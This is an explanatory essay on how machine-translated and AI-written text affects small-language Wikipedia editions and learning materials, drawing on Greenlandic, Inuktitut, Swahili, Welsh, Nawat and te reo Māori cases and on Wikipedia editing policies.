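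*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Judah, 2025, MIT Technology Review) reports that when Kenneth Wehr, who had studied Greenlandic, took charge of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, he began by deleting almost everything. People who did not speak the language had written nearly all of the articles, and a growing number of them had pasted in machine translations. The articles contained grammatical mistakes and meaningless words, and one gave Canada a population of 41. Eurac Research's *Greenland* adds that many pages looked like plausible Greenlandic to outsiders.

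The deletions did not solve the problem, because people kept adding machine-written articles and Wehr was the only active administrator. The committee agreed to close the edition on 12 September 2025. It noted that most articles were short or unintelligible, that the edition had barely grown in five years, and that people in Greenland seemed to have a negative view of it. It also considered the machine-generated nonsense a risk to the language. Any remaining articles were to go to the Wikimedia Incubator, where volunteers develop new editions.

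Machine translation was only part of the reason for the closure, because the edition had never had a community of writers and better software would not have created one. Danish still dominates upper secondary education and much of the administration in Greenland, which may help explain why so few people wrote encyclopaedia articles in Greenlandic.

### Estimates for other small editions

Volunteers on four African-language editions told Judah that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also checked the edition in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

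These are rough estimates. The volunteers know their editions well, but they did not count errors in a random sample. The Inuktitut figure covers pages with any machine-translated passages, so the machine-translated share of the text could be much lower.

*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), which compares Wikipedia editions, flagged an article if its creator used Wikipedia's translation tool or had a username ending in "bot", or if accounts with such usernames made up more than half of its recent editors. It flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 15% in Hindi and at most 7% in most European editions.

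The Swahili figure is close to the volunteers' estimates but measures something different. It includes translations that a fluent speaker corrected, and it leaves out text that someone pasted from another program. The 106 articles also cover topics chosen for the comparison, so the percentage may not apply to the whole edition.

More languages could soon have this problem. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*, Wikimedia's translation service, MinT, supports more than 70 languages that other services do not. Twenty-seven of these have no Wikipedia yet, so machine translation could produce much of the text in their first editions.

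### A study of 132 editions

Machine translation seems to have worked much better across Wikipedia as a whole. *The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, *Management Science*, 2026) covers 132 language editions from 2017 to 2020. Since 2015, Wikipedia has had a tool that shows editors an article next to a machine-translated draft, which they can correct and publish. The Wikimedia Foundation added Google Translate to it in January 2019.

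Ninety of the editions had gained access to Google Translate by August 2020. The other 42 had not, because Google did not support their languages. Zhu and Walker used these 42 editions, together with earlier activity in all of them, to estimate how many translations the 90 would have published without Google Translate.

Access to Google Translate added an average of 71 translated articles per edition per month. In the last six months of the study, the gain was 119 a month, or 139% of the earlier average of 85. Editors deleted a smaller share of translated articles than before, and an automatic quality score rose slightly. New translations attracted as many readers as older ones, and each got 80 to 90 views a month.

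Editions in the top tenth by number of editors, articles or readers gained three to four times as much as those in the middle, and over ten times as much as the smallest. Differences in how well Google translated each language did not explain the gap, and the largest editions also gained more relative to their size. The share of translations made from English rose from 68% to 81%.

Editors used the tool to fill some gaps in coverage. Women were the subjects of 37% of the translated biographies, about twice their share of biographies in English Wikipedia. But articles about places in sub-Saharan Africa increased by only 0.4 a month.

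Zhu and Walker explain the overall increase by saying that machine translation lets people who know a subject but are not fluent in a language produce drafts for native speakers to correct. They also warn that the drafts may overwhelm a community with few editors. That fits the Greenlandic edition, where one administrator had to check everything.

### Whether the study would detect bad language

The study's quality measures would probably miss many of the errors that Wehr found. The automatic score is based on features such as references, sections, length and images. Wikipedia's translation tool copies formatting, links and citations from the original, so an article full of invented words could get a good score. Page views don't measure whether people could understand an article.

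A falling deletion rate is better evidence, but it depends on someone reading the articles and removing bad ones. Zhu and Walker also combined deletions from all languages, because monthly rates in small editions varied too much. Before 2019, 50 languages received 95% of the translated articles. If half the articles in the remaining languages were unreadable, but editors deleted only a tenth of those, this would add just 0.25 percentage points to the combined deletion rate (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1).

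The data also leave out some of the places where problems are most likely. Zhu and Walker excluded editions with fewer than 20 translations in four years, and those where translations in any month exceeded 20 times the usual number. Such jumps suggest bots or organised campaigns, so excluding them makes sense in a study of ordinary editing, but it also removes some mass publishing from the data. The records cover only articles made with Wikipedia's tool, not text pasted in from elsewhere. Google Translate did not support Greenlandic until 2024, well after the data end.

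The study is therefore good evidence that translation tools help communities with enough editors, but it provides little evidence on whether articles in the smallest editions are readable. Speakers could check by reading random articles from before and after 2019, much as volunteers did in the 2021 audit of web corpora.

### How a feedback loop could develop

If developers train models on bad machine-written articles, the models may write worse articles, which people may then publish. Machine-written articles can quickly outnumber human-written ones in an edition. For example, an edition that starts with 1,000 human-written articles and gains 50 human-written and 500 machine-written ones a year would be mostly machine-written within three years.

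| Year | Human-written | Machine-written | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1,050 | 500 | 32% |
| 2 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 48% |
| 3 | 1,150 | 1,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 77% |

The machine-written share of all articles would eventually approach 91%, the proportion of new articles that are machine-written. If speakers rejected four in five of the machine-written articles, the share would be only 21% after three years. Article length also matters, because a model's training depends on the amount of text and not just the number of articles. If the machine-written articles were half as long as the others, they would make up 39% of the text after three years instead of 57%.

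Training on a large share of machine-written text does not necessarily make models worse without limit. Suppose a translation system trained only on human-written text makes errors in 10% of its sentences, and a system trained on flawed text adds that text's error rate to its own 10%. If the first system wrote 57% of a Wikipedia edition, 5.7% of the edition's sentences have errors, so the next system makes errors in 15.7%. If each new system's output replaces the old machine-written text, the rate next rises to about 19% and eventually levels off at about 23%. With a machine-written share of 21%, it levels off at about 13%. The example assumes that Wikipedia is the only training text and that nothing else about the systems improves.

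The first two steps of the loop do happen. People publish uncorrected machine translation in small Wikipedia editions, and developers train models on Wikipedia. Wikipedia and Bible sites dominate the text for many small languages in FineWeb-2.

There is some evidence that bad articles make models worse. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2026) compares models trained on raw and filtered Wikipedia text. Models trained on the filtered text mostly did as well or better, with the largest gains in lower-quality editions. But the removed text included placeholder pages, bot-written articles and text in the wrong language or script, so the result does not isolate the effect of machine translation. Machine-translated text can also help, as it did in the South American translation experiments, so its effect probably depends on how good the translations are and how much other text is available.

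The last step, in which a model damaged by such text produces worse articles that people then publish, is an inference, because none of these studies followed a language through the whole loop. Overall, newer models translate low-resource languages better, so any damage has not outweighed other improvements in the languages tested. Very small languages could be an exception.

The cause of degenerate text can be hard to identify, as it is for Inuktitut. In *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*, Baker (2026) quotes Ali Mehdi of Heritage Lab, which makes tools for Indigenous languages, as saying that ChatGPT answers Inuktitut questions in gibberish. Mehdi attributes this to the use of Inuit data without consent. Lack of consent would not by itself make the output worse, but it may mean that no speakers checked the data. Bad Wikipedia articles or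 a shortage of Inuktitut text could also have contributed.

Machine-written articles could also hide a decline in quality. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimate that language models have affected about 1% of Wikipedia text in certain categories. They warn that if such text enters translation tests based on Wikipedia, models' scores could rise even if their translations don't improve. A model might match a reference translation simply because a similar model wrote it.

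### Phrasebooks, dictionaries and traditional teachings

Judah reports that AI-written books for learners of Inuktitut, Cree and Manx have appeared on Amazon. A linguist who examined an Inuktitut phrasebook called it "complete nonsense". Buyers cannot correct a bad book the way editors can correct a Wikipedia article. The people most likely to buy such a book are among the least able to notice its mistakes, particularly when invented words follow the language's rules, as many of the invented Irish words did.

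Errors in an AI-made dictionary could do even more harm, because people use dictionaries to check whether a word is real. Some software also checks a model's writing against word lists, and it would accept an invented word that got into the list.

AI-written accounts of Indigenous teachings may be even harder to check. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) explains that speakers of Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, pass on much of their knowledge by word of mouth. Someone who suspected that a model had invented a Nawat tradition might find no written source to compare it with and have to ask the community.

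### Council documents in te reo Māori

Public bodies have a financial reason to use AI translation. The NZ Herald reports that Kaipara District Council in northern New Zealand tested AI translation on its annual plan, which could have cost $14,000 to translate into te reo Māori (the Māori language). The mayor, Craig Jepson, said the translation had passed internal and external checks, but the chief executive, Jason Marris, said an outside Māori language expert had found that it needed changes "to reflect correct wording and local language characteristics".

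The article does not say how many changes the translation needed, so the test shows little about its quality. The article also does not estimate how much the council would save after paying an expert to correct the text. Marris said that language experts would review any translation and that the council would ask iwi (tribes) to review bilingual documents.

Some Māori objected to the use of AI itself, as well as to its inaccuracy. Pera Paniora, the councillor for the council's Māori ward, called the use of AI "highly disrespectful" and said it could never reproduce the concepts expressed in te reo. She and Dame Naida Glavish, another Māori leader, said iwi did not want AI to translate the language at all.

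### Scams in more languages

Poor translation used to give speakers of small languages some protection from fraud. Scammers had to pay a human translator or send messages that speakers would immediately find odd. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *The use of AI to target regional, culturally significant language groups* that language models could remove this protection. Scammers can also use models to learn about a community's customs, which makes it easier to pose as a member.

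The agency says criminals already use models in these ways, but it gives no figures for AI-written scams. Scams in Māori and Pacific languages make up a small minority of the incidents people report to it. Its warning of an increase is therefore a forecast. The agency suggests that people who rarely see scams in their own language may be more likely to believe one, and recommends teaching them about the risk in advance.

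It also asks developers to consider this risk before training models in these languages. Models that write better Māori would help both learners and scammers. But withholding good models to prevent fraud would deprive a whole community of their benefits, and scammers could still use other developers' models.

### Māori views on AI and the language

Some Māori experts worried early on that AI would write their language too well. RNZ's *How will ChatGPT impact te reo Māori?* (2023) describes a test by Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato. He found ChatGPT's Māori good, which made him ask where OpenAI had got the data. He suspected it came from social media.

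Keegan also feared that people might gradually adopt ChatGPT's version of the language instead of traditional Māori. He connected this to earlier losses of control over land and education, and described Māori data and stories as "kind of our last control over ourselves".

His assessment contrasts with the serious errors Llama 2 made in the Waikato experiments, but the two models were very different, and RNZ describes only an informal test. Even grammatical Māori can read like a translation, and readers may be more likely to copy such text than obvious nonsense.

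Keegan was nevertheless generally positive about AI. He thought it could be useful if Māori trained it, iwi controlled it, and it did not send their data to a large company. Ngapera Riley, who runs the data organisation Figure.NZ, preferred to make information open despite the risk of misuse. She wanted Māori to be actively involved, and she wanted people to check what ChatGPT wrote.

Sonny Ngatai, who promotes te reo, wanted to see it everywhere, from chocolate wrappers to ChatGPT. But he would limit the use of Māori stories and tikanga (customs), where he thought intellectual property rights mattered most. Under those limits, a company could build a Māori chatbot but not use every Māori text for it.

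Some Māori organisations are building their own tools. Te Hiku Media, for example, has developed speech recognition for te reo Māori from recordings that communities contributed. Such a tool can help people search and transcribe recordings of fluent speakers without having to compose new Māori text.

### Review by speakers

The Welsh Wikipedia shows that AI can be useful when a speaker of the language checks its work. *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* (Evans, 2026) describes how the National Library of Wales created 1,000 biographies of people in film, television and music. The Welsh edition has 29 active editors, compared with nearly 39,000 for English.

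Evans took dates, places and lists of films from Wikidata, Wikimedia's public database, and put them into standard sentences. Evans used ChatGPT only to summarise the English article in 100 to 150 words of Welsh. The Welsh was sometimes poor when ChatGPT did this in one step, but much better when it summarised the article first and then translated the summary.

Evans then proofread every summary and published a sample for other Welsh editors to review. Almost all the texts needed small corrections. ChatGPT often translated "silent films" as "ffilmau tawel" ("quiet films"), but he could fix repeated mistakes like this in all the articles at once. He found very few factual errors and no information that wasn't in the source.

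Evans estimates that the process took a fraction of the time needed to write the articles from scratch, but he doesn't report the hours. He assessed his own project, so an independent check would be useful. The method may not work as well in Greenlandic or Inuktitut, where a model is likely to make more mistakes and correcting its text could take longer than writing a new article.

By contrast, a group of native speakers, learners and activists revived the Nawat Wikipedia after it had been dormant for years, although El Salvador's 2024 census counted only 1,135 native speakers. They held workshops on coining new words, translating the site's interface and contributing articles. Wikimedia made the edition official in January 2026, after 16 years in the Incubator, and it now has more than 1,000 articles.

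Global Voices gives no measure of the articles' quality, and the edition is too new to show whether the group will last. But Greenlandic speakers, who are about 50 times as numerous, could not sustain an edition, so the number of speakers matters less than whether some of them want to write and maintain one.

### Edition rules and labels

In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned editors from adding text generated by language models to new or existing articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors can still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing. They may also use AI to translate articles from other language editions if they know the source language well enough to check the result (heise online, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*).

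The rule does not cover other languages. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* reports that each edition makes its own rules, and that Spanish Wikipedia had already banned using language models to create or expand articles. It also warns that AI-generated text is hard to detect and may survive on pages that few editors watch. Small editions have many such pages. A total ban would also have stopped the Welsh project, so it may be better for small editions to require that a fluent speaker approve each article.

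None of these accounts measures whether the rules have reduced the amount of bad text. In an edition with one active administrator, a rule may make deleting an article easier to justify, but someone still has to find the article first.

Wikipedia's translation tool tags the articles it creates, and *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* used these tags to identify many of the machine-assisted articles in Swahili. Corpus builders could use the same tags to exclude those articles or give them less weight, but the tags do not show whether a speaker corrected an article. A separate label for articles that a fluent speaker has checked would be more useful, since it would not require anyone to detect AI-written text.

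### Community control of data

Inuit developers are also trying to keep control of their language data. Heritage Lab worked with community members to make an Inuktitut translation tool more accurate. Robin Anawak, a researcher in Iqaluit, is developing another tool to help people learn the language, and he sees great potential in AI for this. Surveys suggest that fewer young Inuit now speak Inuktitut very well. Baker gives no accuracy figures for either tool, so it is unclear whether they perform better than large commercial models.

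A community that controls its data can have a say in who uses its recordings and texts, and for what purpose. It still cannot remove material that companies have already collected, or stop outsiders from publishing machine translations. If a community withholds its best text while bad Wikipedia articles remain freely available, commercial models may learn more of the language from those articles. A community could reduce this risk by licensing some checked text for training while keeping stories and other sensitive material private.
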